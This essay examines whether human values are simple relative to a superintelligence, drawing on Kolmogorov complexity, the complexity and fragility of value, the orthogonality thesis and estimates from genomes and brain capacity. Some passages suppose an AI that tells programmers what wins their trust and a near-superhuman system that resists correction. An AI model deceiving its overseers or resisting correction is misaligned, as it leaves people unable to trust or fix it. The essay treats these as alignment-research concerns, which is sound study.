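# Whether human values are simple to a superintelligence, and how to measure complexity relative to a mind

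## What it means to call human values complex

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues what people want. One of the field's older claims is that human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a machine's goal. The claim matters most for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, because its goals would probably determine what happens. A frequent reply is that "complex" means complex to a human, and that a much larger mind could find the same values simple. Both the claim and the reply are hard to judge without a fixed measure of complexity and a clear account of what a description of human values must contain.

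The claim that human values are complex is about a value specification, which is a description complete enough to rank outcomes as humans would rank them, at least on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and popularised the claim, illustrated how demanding this standard is in an essay on wishes, which Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. Wishing for her survival would also be inadequate, because she could survive with terrible burns, which is worse than coming out unhurt. The specification must include every such judgement, even about outcomes that nobody has yet imagined. It must also include the judgements people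 would reach only on reflection, after learning more or thinking longer.

### Measuring the length of a description

Computer scientists measure the length of a description by its Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who first published on the subject in 1963. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a programming language or universal computer, and the length varies somewhat with the choice. People can encode any text, picture or set of rules as a string of bits, so a value specification has a Kolmogorov complexity too.

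One line of code can print a million-bit string that repeats 01 half a million times, so K(x) for that string is perhaps a few hundred bits. A string that records a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself. For a program more than 20 bits shorter, that is fewer than one string in a million.

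A string x can look random and still have a low K(x). The binary digits of pi look like coin tosses, but a short program can compute as many of them as one likes. There is also no general procedure for finding K(x). Finding a short program for x proves that K(x) is small, but failing to find one, even after a long search, does not prove that K(x) is large. Similarly, one short and correct specification of human values would refute the claim that they are incompressible, but the failure of every ethical system so far would not prove it.

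### The complexity-of-value thesis

Yudkowsky was already using "complex" in this technical sense in *Fake Utility Functions*, an early essay in which he wrote that a human brain implements "a thousand shards of desire". He states the thesis more fully in *Complexity of value*, his entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. According to the thesis, an AI that is to act acceptably well without looking further at humans must have preferences that contain a large amount of data. Such an AI receives no more advice, examples or observations of people once its programmer has finished, so whatever it needs to know about good and bad must already be inside it.

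The condition about not looking further at humans is important because it means the thesis never ruled out a short specification that has the AI learn human values from humans themselves. Yudkowsky exempts what he calls meta solutions, such as an AI that detects ambiguities and asks people about them, or one that works out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer (his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition). Another Arbital entry, which Barnett quotes, says that a function of this sort could plausibly be much less complex than the values written out in full, but that as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly met a fatal objection.

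The intuitive case for the thesis starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace, novelty and a good reputation. Yudkowsky denies that a page of Python code could encode the list. He also argues against shortening it by treating some values as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. Freedom and happiness tend to go together in ordinary life because people have limited power. An agent that cared only about happiness and could only nudge the world might well grant people a little more freedom, but one with full control would have better options, and would produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, whether or not they were free.

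Single items on the list are also hard to define. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each time, the programmer has to add a fact that the earlier answers did not imply, such as that friendships should be with real people. Yudkowsky calls this the intrinsic complexity of value, meaning that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He also calls the dialogue a very bad example, offered for the intuition. His caution is warranted, because the dialogue shows only that his imagined listener could not easily infer the facts from one another. A listener who already had human concepts of friendship and pretence would have needed fewer corrections.

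Yudkowsky also claims that no elegant principle can replace the list, and he supports this with a counting argument: fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is far smaller, below one in 10²³, because ten bytes are eighty bits. But the argument is weaker than either number suggests, because it concerns strings drawn at random. Evolution and culture did not draw human values at random, and the products of orderly processes, including English prose, usually compress well. The remaining evidence is that past attempts to reduce all value to one principle have failed, from Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction to the compression of sensory information. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no central demonstration that all such proposals must fail. *Complexity of value*, a shorter LessWrong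 wiki entry, also raises the possibility that only some of the things people value matter morally, and that those form a tractable subset.

Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex could be true even if their Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), were low. Suppose a machine with only 100 internal states could pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out relatively similar to humanity. K(x) would then be low, but Yudkowsky does not count this against his thesis, because the machine would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and destroy thinking beings along the way. He asks whether a simple specification is available "relative to viable and acceptable real-world methodologies for AI development", which means one that people could find and use.

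Yudkowsky contrasts morality with epistemology, the theory of how to form true beliefs. In principle, most of epistemology might be covered by two notions, preferring simpler hypotheses (Occam's razor) and shifting belief towards the hypotheses that match the evidence (Bayesian updating). Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit, whether bright snakes are poisonous and who is plotting against whom. Those questions share a core with every other factual question, which is why the same kind of brain later worked out general relativity. Yudkowsky expects that an AI that learns to answer many different factual questions will also learn that core, and will go on to answer questions unlike any in its training.

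On his account, morality has no such core and resembles a machine with many independent gears. A system that behaves well on problems A, B and C may have acquired only the gears those problems use, so it may go wrong on a very different problem D. The worry is that an AI's abilities will extend to new situations while its good conduct does not. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere deserves suspicion, because it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. That inference depends on the answers having no apparent source, and a system trained on a great deal of human writing has an obvious one.

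### Why complexity looked like an obstacle

This is alarming because intelligence need not bring good values with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he formulated the orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral truths, since an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them. He also makes clear that the thesis concerns logical possibility. The Alignment Forum entry *Orthogonality thesis* limits the claim in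 the same way. Paperclip makers and nice AIs are both possible designs, and the thesis does not cover which of them anyone would want to build.

Complexity affects which of these designs people can reach. Yudkowsky observes that if a machine that pursued human values were scarcely more complex than one that maximised diamonds, building a nice AI might not be especially hard, even though many other AIs are possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This is clearly true if the goal is to calculate the digits of pi, which a few lines of code can define, but less clearly true if the goal is to make paperclips, because the program would also need some way to tell a paperclip from other bent wire.

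According to a related thesis, the fragility of value, an AI whose goals left out even a little of what humans care about could produce a future that most people today would reject. If this is right, a long specification is a problem because an approximate one would not give approximately good results. LessWrong's entry compares this to a telephone number, where someone who dials nine digits out of ten correctly does not reach a person 90 per cent similar to their friend. Yudkowsky's example is an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, which may produce none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it.

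Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes minds that each lack one part of human values. A mind that had every human value except boredom might replay a single optimal experience until the end of time. Another might value the feelings that people enjoy without requiring that they be about anything, and so feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that all would be. These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky refers the reader elsewhere for most of the supporting argument. They also assume an agent that pushes its goal to the limit. A mind that aimed at modest improvements would do less damage with the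 same gap in its values.

Fragility and complexity are separate properties. The ten digits of a telephone number amount to only about 33 bits, yet one wrong digit ruins it. A photograph may run to millions of bits and still be recognizable after losing many pixels. Shortening a description can even make it more fragile, because compression removes the redundancy that lets a reader recover from errors. So even if human values turn out to have a short specification for a superintelligence, it might be just as easy to get disastrously wrong as a long one.

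A commenter on the Arbital entry raised a related doubt about how much the degree of complexity matters. The commenter argued that even if all humans were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish.

### Writing values down, understanding them, pursuing them

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky concluded that a wise strategy would rely on detailed learning of human values. But "specifying values" to a machine can mean several tasks, and the length of the specification affects each one differently. Barnett distinguishes between writing values down, getting an AI to understand them, and getting it to pursue them.

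Writing values down means producing an explicit function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. People could inspect and query this function, and a programmer could connect it to a general-purpose maximiser. Length matters most directly for this task, at least for someone doing it by hand. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, compares the task to recognising cats in pictures, where a direct rule is implausibly difficult to program but a system can learn one from examples. Barnett infers that complexity is a reason not to hand-code values but little evidence about whether alignment is hard. Yudkowsky is less optimistic on Arbital, where he argues that the labelled examples may not contain distinctions that settle all 1,000 bytes, and that leaving 50 of them ambiguous could be very bad.

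An AI understands human values if its model of the world includes an accurate account of what people want. That account may be of no use to anyone else, since the AI could lie about it or stay silent. For this reason, Barnett treats understanding human values as a different achievement from having an explicit function. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Barnett also quotes, remembers people usually taking it for granted that an AI would read Wikipedia, observe some humans and figure out what it needed to know about value.

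Pursuing values means acting to bring about the outcomes they favour. MIRI's agenda uses contraception as an example of how one can understand a purpose without pursuing it. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraceptives as a result. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, explains this gap using David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", since an agent's goals contain information that its picture of reality does not supply. He argues that for any mind that prefers a flourishing civilisation to a universe of paperclips, there is a slightly different possible mind with the opposite preference. Reversing the preference means changing "greater than" to "less than", which takes very few bits however long the description of civilisation is. Researchers still disagree about how hard it is in practice to make an agent pursue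 the intended values.

Measuring complexity in pages of Python suits a programmer who has to type the specification. A mind that has to hold the specification would measure it against its own memory and stock of concepts. Bostrom allows for something similar in his qualifications to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations because they would place significant demands on memory, and an agent may have reason to discard part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than that part is likely to justify. Both constraints matter less for a larger mind. In the essay on wishes, Yudkowsky accepted that a finite message could describe all the judgements a human brain would make, but added that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". He did not say what the complexity should be compared with. Calling human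 values complex therefore requires saying which mind they are complex for. If they are complex for us but not for a superintelligence, it is still an open question whether that makes the superintelligence any easier to align.

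## The argument from the size of the brain, step by step

One argument that human values are complex only to humans appeals to physical size. Whatever a person values must fit inside a human brain. A superintelligence could have vastly more memory than a brain, so it could store the same values in a small part of that memory and would find them simple. The version of this argument that measures size by the brain's neurons has no known original source, so the six steps below are a reconstruction. Several writers have argued for or against individual steps without putting forward the whole argument.

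1. Human brains hold human values, so a description of those values fits within the capacity of a brain.
2. Human values take up only part of that capacity, because brains also see, move, speak and remember.
3. A larger mind can hold the same content in a smaller share of its capacity.
4. A better reasoner can also find a shorter encoding of the same content.
5. The difficulty of specifying values to a mind depends on how complex they are relative to that mind.
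6. So the complexity of human values is no real obstacle when the mind is a superintelligence.

If the conclusion is right, the complexity-of-value thesis on Arbital could still be true, but it would no longer be much of a reason to worry.

### Share and length

A larger memory or a better encoding would make human values a smaller part of a mind, but only a better encoding would shorten their representation. Let the representation length L be the number of bits a particular mind uses to encode human values in its own concepts, and let C be the total number of bits that mind can store. The capacity share is L/C, which falls if C rises or L falls. The figures in this table are invented, and the unit could be any fixed number of bits.

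| Mind | Length L | Capacity C | Share L/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Larger memory, same encoding | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Same memory, better encoding | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Larger memory and better encoding | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |

Someone who has to send the mind a description of human values benefits only if L falls. A 5-gigabyte film fills 1 per cent of a 500-gigabyte drive and 0.1 per cent of a 5-terabyte drive, but it takes the same time to download to either. Compressing the film to 1 gigabyte makes both downloads five times as fast.

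For any finite L, the share L/C also approaches zero as C grows, whether L is the length of a description of human values or of a million random digits. L cannot shrink in the same way. A better reasoner may find a program whose length is closer to the Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), but no reasoner can lower K(x) itself. An encoding much shorter than K(x) is possible only in a mind whose concepts already carry some of the content.

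A larger C does provide more room for human values. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, observes in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that sufficiently complex goals may need a sufficiently intelligent agent to represent them well. In the discussion below the essay, she gives the example that animals that cannot do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. This agrees with Bostrom's qualification about memory, so a larger C could remove one way for alignment to fail, in which the AI has no space for human values or discards parts of them. Once C is comfortably greater than L, however, increasing it further helps little.

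Human values can take up a small share of a mind's memory and still be hard to specify. A 256-bit encryption key takes up a negligible part of a phone's memory, but someone still has to supply all 256 bits, and a hundred times more memory would not make the phone better at guessing them. If "complex relative to a mind" means taking up a large share of its memory, the key is a counterexample to the claim that difficulty depends on relative complexity. If it means having a long description in the mind's own concepts, the claim is more plausible, but the size of the memory is irrelevant. The conclusion then depends on whether a superintelligence would have a shorter description of human values than a brain has.

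### Whether human values fit in a brain

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, an essay by the pseudonymous Q Home, defends the claim that brains hold human values. Its principle is that by default humans care only about variables (changeable features of the world) that they could in principle easily comprehend or influence. Something that people could not comprehend or influence in the past could not have become one of their values. New values grow out of old ones, so people come to care about something difficult only when it resembles or connects to something easier.

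Q Home applies the principle to diamonds. People are most likely to care about images of diamonds or the clouds of atoms they call diamonds. They are less likely to care about a diamond's individual atoms, which are too small to handle, or single photons bouncing off the diamond, which are too fast to follow. They are least likely to care about quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and other objects. Similarly, someone playing *Super Mario Bros.* will care about Mario's position, which changes smoothly and responds to simple inputs, and not about the value of the game's random number generator.

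Q Home hopes that simple rules could pick out the things humans care about, much as players find where a game stores their number of lives. The player loses a life, discards every stored number that did not fall, and repeats this until only a few candidates remain. Q Home regards the principle as true of humans a priori, which seems too strong. The exception for anything that connects to something simpler could cover almost any counterexample, which makes the principle harder to refute but less informative.

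The principle also limits which things people value, but not how complex their way of valuing them can be. A song is easy to comprehend, but the judgement that it is beautiful depends on machinery in the brain that the listener does not understand. A description of human values might have to include much of that machinery. This does not undermine the first step of the size argument, which requires brains to contain whatever produces people's judgements but does not require people to comprehend it.

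A complete description of someone's brain, together with a description of a case they have to judge, would be enough in principle to work out what they would say about it today. The brain's description is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of their values. A more serious doubt about this bound is that a person's values cover so many edge cases and trade-offs that perhaps only a far larger mind could survey them all. A list of every judgement the person would make could indeed be much longer than a description of their brain, but Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest program that generates the list, just as a short program can generate the digits of pi.

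What they would say today may differ from what they would say on reflection. A value specification therefore needs a procedure for reflection, covering what people should learn, for how long they should think and perhaps in what order they should meet the arguments. It also needs a rule for telling a person's values apart from their habits and mistakes, and a way to combine the values of people who disagree. With a small allowance for joining the parts together, the upper bound is

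K(values) ≤ K(brains) + K(rule for picking out values) + K(procedure for reflecting and combining).

The additional terms might be short, but nobody has managed to write them down. In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor describes one difficulty with the rule for picking out values. Suppose Alice wants good food in her own stomach. If Bob copied that goal exactly as it appears in her brain, he would feed himself. To satisfy Alice, he has to translate the goal from her point of view to his, and Taylor thinks a general theory of such translation would be hard to work out.

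The second step, that values take up only part of the brain, is uncertain. *Neuroscience and Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the hope that brains contain clean values, or clean generators of values, which researchers could understand without understanding everything else. If they do not, human morality may require all of the brain's computations. The essay draws a pessimistic conclusion about methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. A model trained this way does not simulate an entire brain, so it would lack some of the computation that morality needs.

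In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor gives reasons to expect that values do not separate cleanly from beliefs. Parts of the brain that seem to store values may resemble the functions some learning algorithms use to score actions, and those functions mix built-in preferences with facts learned from experience. Language and reflection also change what people act on, as they did for the philosopher Peter Singer.

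*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels that carry little information, so that a tiny genetic change can alter behaviour in a limited way. It also argues that without such channels, inferring people's goals from their behaviour would take an unreasonable number of observations. Its author spent a few hours on the argument and is confident in its direction but not in the numbers. Even if the argument is right, a description of human values has to include more than these channels. A hunger signal might take very few bits, but what a hungry person wants also depends on what they know about food.

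The size argument does not need this step. Even if human values took up a brain's entire capacity, a mind with a million times that capacity could hold them in a millionth of its memory. Researchers, however, would be unable to study the values separately.

A brain may also use more bits for its values than the shortest description needs. In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor suggests that human values are probably redundant, like trained neural networks, which still perform well after losing some of their neurons. If so, a superintelligence could save space by removing the redundancy, but this would make the values more fragile. The redundancy is partly why Taylor rejects the fragility of value as Yudkowsky states it.

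### Whether a better reasoner has a shorter description

A bigger brain could shorten an encoding indirectly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes brains as compressing the complexity of the world by extracting certain features. Many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to follow every step. Brains cope by using "pockets of reducibility", where a shortcut exists, and a bigger brain might be able to hold more of these in mind. A mind with more concepts can often describe the same thing more briefly, so a rise in C could cause a fall in L. But the extra shortcuts might concern turbulence or protein folding and not shorten a description of friendship.

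Taylor suggests more specifically that values have a shorter description relative to a mind if they re-use parts of its architecture. Her example is a mind that builds abstract algebraic structures and finds analogies between them and the world. Goals expressed in terms of those structures would have a short description relative to that mind.

If she is right, human values might well have a shorter encoding for a human than for a superintelligence. Someone who wants to avoid pain, or to keep a friend's respect, relies on machinery for pain and social feeling that their brain already has. A mind without that machinery would have to include a description of it in the encoding, unless it had already built a detailed model of people for some other purpose. So we can't assume that the better reasoner has the shorter encoding of every goal.

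More intelligent agents also tend to revise their ontology, their inventory of what exists. Taylor argues that goals formed in an old ontology often fit the new one awkwardly. She suggests that paperclips seem most relevant to a mind at roughly human level and become a less natural category for a more intelligent one. She knows of no satisfactory method for translating a goal into a new ontology. This is a reason to think that L could rise with intelligence. The rise would probably be small, because a mind can keep an old concept after it acquires better ones, as physicists do when they tell a paperclip from a staple.

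Even if a superintelligence has a shorter encoding of human values, people may be unable to use it, because a codeword saves time only when the sender and receiver share a codebook. In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor points out that an AI would have different concepts from humans, partly because some human concepts are mistaken and partly because its mind has a different architecture. This makes it hard to say which target in the AI's model corresponds to what a human wants, though she allows that training on human data could bring the two sets of concepts closer. A better reasoner would also have shorter encodings of many other goals, so its encoding of human values could be shorter without those values being any easier to pick out from the other goals.

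### Whether difficulty depends on the receiving mind

A common argument for pessimism about alignment implies that the mind receiving a concept hardly matters. It holds that a particular concept is harder to find, or to build into an AI, the greater its algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. Producing one specific complicated goal takes a lot of selection, although producing an arbitrary one is easy.

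By the same argument, "good" is a smaller target than "smart". The core of intelligence can be stated briefly as searching through possible actions, finding those expected to maximise some quantity, and taking them. Working versions are much larger, as brains and language models show, but many different designs would succeed. Human values consist of many drives that overlap and conflict. Reflection can simplify them somewhat, but hardly to a few pages.

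This comparison is uneven because the short formula for intelligence leaves out which quantity to maximise and how to search efficiently. A formula for goodness that left out as much, such as "do what people would want if they knew more", would be just as short. If we count everything a working system needs, competence in the real world might take more bits than human values do. "Good" could still be the smaller target, because the size of a target also depends on how many designs hit it. A great many kinds of mind could be smart, and training on almost any difficult task will favour smart ones.

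Whether a goal's absolute complexity makes it harder to give to a mind depends on how the goal gets there. Someone who guesses at random will hit a particular 20-bit string about once in a million attempts. Someone who knows the string can dictate it in 20 bits. If the mind already has the right concept among about 1,000 equally likely candidates, ten bits are enough to single it out, however long its definition is. The receiving mind makes a difference only in this last case, because it already has the concept.

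Taylor expresses the underlying disagreement in terms of program length. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis says that pursuing a goal intelligently involves no extra difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. She takes this to imply that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant.

If this formula is right, a given goal adds the same number of bits to every mind, so difficulty does not depend on the receiver. Taylor rejects the formula because a goal that re-uses parts of the mind's architecture adds fewer bits than it would alone. She is probably right that such overlap exists. But the reduction depends on how well the particular goal matches the particular mind, so a goal does not generally add fewer bits to a mind just because that mind is more intelligent.

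In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Roger Dearnaley also measures complexity relative to the receiver. He counts the length of a description in a form that the receiving system "could actually understand and use". With unlimited computing power, he argues, one could simulate human societies starting from little more than the human genome and some facts about the environment, and study the simulated people until their values were clear. But he sets that description aside because even a system that had recently become far more intelligent than humans might be unable to unpack it. A commenter on the essay adds that the most relevant measure may be how much information it takes to specify human values to a system that already has a snapshot of the internet, which would be much less.

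Dearnaley has in mind a receiver that is only mildly superhuman, yet already potentially dangerous. The size argument's conclusion is about a superintelligence, but people will have to specify values to the systems that come before it. If one of those systems is capable enough to resist correction, it will be too late to use a shorter encoding that only its successors could understand.

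## How many bits human values might take

Nobody has written a complete specification of human values, so we can't count its bits. The available numbers are sizes of things that resemble one, such as a genome, a library on human welfare or the contents of an adult's memory. They range from about a megabyte to about a terabyte, and most of that spread comes from measuring different things.

### Dearnaley's textbooks

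Roger Dearnaley makes the most explicit estimate in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*. He starts with the data a computer without limits would need to simulate societies: the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a farming culture, the table that translates DNA into proteins, and some facts about Earth's climate and chemistry. He puts the total at around 10 gigabytes, or 80 billion bits. The human genome accounts for less than a tenth of this. It has about 3 billion bases, and each takes two bits because there are four possible letters, so the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

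Dearnaley uses the information in the genome as an upper bound on the complexity of human values, leaving aside what history and social context add. He thinks the bound may be ten or a hundred times too high, because much of the genome probably has little effect and some of the rest is predictable from the fact that it builds a viable intelligent species. His other estimates are for a mildly superhuman AI, which could not unpack such a compressed description.

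Dearnaley asks how much people would have to tell an AI about humans before they could trust it to cure cancer. The AI would have to know that people want cancer cured, which tradeoffs they would accept, and how to avoid killing everyone along the way, but people would not have to tell it the cure. For a high estimate, he imagines a bookcase of textbooks on each of about a hundred subjects, including medicine, ergonomics, sociology and ecology. With a hundred 1,000-page volumes per subject, that is ten million pages, or about 100 gigabytes. Many illustrations might raise it to a terabyte.

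Dearnaley bases his low estimate on zookeeping. Zookeepers keep most species alive without simulating their biology, and he thinks a competent AI could do the same for one species after reading ten long volumes on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. These twenty volumes hold about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with many pictures. Humans in a zoo would not have a good life, but he prefers that to extinction, and they could tell their keeper what was wrong.

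Dearnaley reaches a similar figure by considering parenting. A handful of good books, about 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve how people raise their children, so he guesses 100 megabytes for everything parents have learned about the task. Parents also have an inborn ability to imagine how other people feel. As a substitute, he gives the AI a language model, which it can use to predict how people would react to a plan. He leaves the model's contents out of his total because developers would build such models anyway.

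His estimate is therefore about 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes of data, which would fit on a USB stick. He ignores compression, which he expects would reduce the size by less than a factor of ten.

As an estimate of the size of a value specification, this range is too high in one respect, because much of a medical textbook consists of facts about bodies that a capable AI could discover for itself. It could not learn from bodies alone which of their possible states people want. The range may also be far too low, because Dearnaley is estimating only what a value-learning AI needs at the start for further learning to bring it closer to human values. He suspects that a final model of those values, in any useful format, "might be truly vast".

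### Getting 99.9 per cent of it right

Dearnaley also disputes how much of this information has to be correct. The telephone-number comparison would make human values a number with between a hundred million and a trillion digits, and he asks what would happen if 99.9 per cent of them were right.

Dearnaley's evidence is that mistakes in practical fields differ greatly in importance. If a bad parent wrote a book on parenting, he would expect to agree with perhaps 90 per cent of its sentences. A zookeeper who was only 90 per cent right would soon kill the animals, but Dearnaley thinks that at 99 or 99.9 per cent we are comparing good keepers with perfect ones. A single error can still be fatal, so he would not want a doctor who had memorised 99.99 per cent of a textbook but believed that large doses of strychnine cure colds.

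All possible errors would be equally serious only if the parts of human values were all about equally vital, which would be a strange coincidence, or if they all interacted strongly. Dearnaley doubts that they all interact strongly, because evolved systems tend to contain feedback loops that stop one change from spreading through everything else. Even in an aeroplane, most parts of the seats, galley and lighting can fail without causing a crash. He makes exceptions for systems that operate close to an engineering limit and for contests with an intelligent opponent who looks for mistakes.

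Dearnaley tests the claim with a story about an extinct alien species. Humans find its texts and videos, learn to grow alien infants in artificial wombs, and consider raising them with robot puppets. An objector says the plan is hopeless because even 99.99 per cent agreement with the aliens' values would leave the children dead or terminally damaged. He finds this implausible, because the humans could consult the aliens' parenting manuals, question a language model trained on their writing, and listen when the children complained. He puts the chance of poisoning the whole first generation below 10 per cent, and the chance of quickly doing better than abusive alien parents above 50 per cent.

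The story makes a good case that caring for people does not require near-perfect knowledge of them. It helps that the human parents want the children to do well, act cautiously and can start again with another group. Dearnaley sets similar conditions for an AI, which must have the fundamentals right, keep trying to improve its model, and avoid transforming society before that model is accurate. Yudkowsky's examples of fragility lack these conditions because they involve a mind that pushes a fixed goal to the limit. Such a mind would choose the outcomes with the highest scores under its specification, and these could easily be the ones with wrong scores, so its errors would not be random. One-thousandth of Dearnaley's range is also between 100 kilobytes and a gigabyte, which is more than enough to contain an error in the fundamentals.

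### Values and the machinery that generates them

If human values came entirely from the genome, its 0.75 gigabytes would settle a good deal. But the alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes human values from their generators, the innate machinery that takes in a large amount of experience and produces a person's values. The genome has to encode only the generators. On this argument, they can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of components that each resemble a crude face detector. Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky that the resulting values are not simple, because people learn the rest from their surroundings. The two sizes are related by

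K(values) ≤ K(generators) + K(experience) + a constant.

Wentworth thinks that if researchers could identify the generators, they could give an AI data like what humans grow up with, and the AI should be able to reconstruct human values to within the ordinary variation between people from similar environments.

One reply is that Stone Age people and modern people have different values although their genes hardly differ. A child born 20,000 years ago and raised today would presumably acquire roughly modern values, so the generators alone cannot determine which values an AI should serve. Somebody also has to choose among upbringings and the values they produce. The reply doesn't dispute Wentworth's bound on the generators, but it implies that they are only part of a value specification. The missing part may take few bits to point to, for instance as the lives that people now alive have led,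 even if it would be very long to write out.

Comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the distinctively human part of the generators is smaller still. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen counts about 125 million base pairs at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of these bits concern the brain. At about one bit per letter, that half equals about 25 million English words, or 30 King James Bibles. A coarse description of every connection in a brain would, by his estimate, take about 70 quadrillion bits.

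Nielsen's figure of 125 million bits is about intelligence and should not be read as the size of human values. Chimpanzees seem to share parts of human motivation, including pain, hunger, attachment to offspring and concern for status. A mind that already had a chimpanzee's drives might need only those 125 million bits to acquire human values, but a computer program has none of those drives to build on.

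### What a brain can store and what a life can teach

The inequality above also needs a figure for experience. One approach is to estimate how much a brain could hold. Most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits per synapse, enough to distinguish 32 strengths. This gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 62.5 terabytes, which they round to 50. Using 4.7 bits per synapse instead would lower the result by only 6 per cent. They call their figure a vast overestimate because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain.

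The number of synapses is uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 paper on the storage needed to record them, multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each and halves the product, since every synapse joins two neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the usual figure of 86 billion neurons to a 2009 study of only four men's brains. With so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other such study Goriely found covered five elderly women and gave an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has clearly explained the difference.

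This dispute matters little for capacity. If the number of synapses per neuron stays the same, replacing the first study's average with the second's lowers the total by about a fifth. Estimates of the synapse count itself differ much more, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ according to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*

Synapses may also be the wrong thing to count. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) collects evidence that they don't store lasting memories. Most of the spines that mark synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks. Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though metamorphosis takes apart the relevant connections. Cook suggests that the machinery for reading DNA might store memories instead, but he presents part of this proposal as speculation. If he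 is right, the 62.5-terabyte figure doesn't measure the brain's long-term memory.

Memory tests can be used to estimate how much people remember without knowing where memories are stored. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, combined several methods to estimate that a normal adult holds around 10⁹ bits of learned information, or 125 megabytes. According to Merkle, people in the experiments Landauer analysed read text, looked at pictures or heard words and music, then answered questions about them minutes or days later. To allow for lucky guesses, researchers often compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material. People retained about 2 bits per second of study, whatever the material. Merkle considers the lifetime total accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it omits skills such as riding a bicycle.

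Zheng and Meister's estimate of how much a person could learn is higher, because they start from the fastest rates of human performance. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. Choosing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. Memory champions take in about 18 bits per second when memorising the order of a pack of cards, and about 5 when memorising binary digits.

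At 10 bits per second, someone who learned without sleeping for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Adding the genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes. If this is right, it is an upper limit on all of one person's knowledge, skills and values, apart from any effects of chance on how the brain develops. Even at 50 bits per second, the highest rate Zheng and Meister list, for recognising objects, a century of learning would give only about 20 gigabytes.

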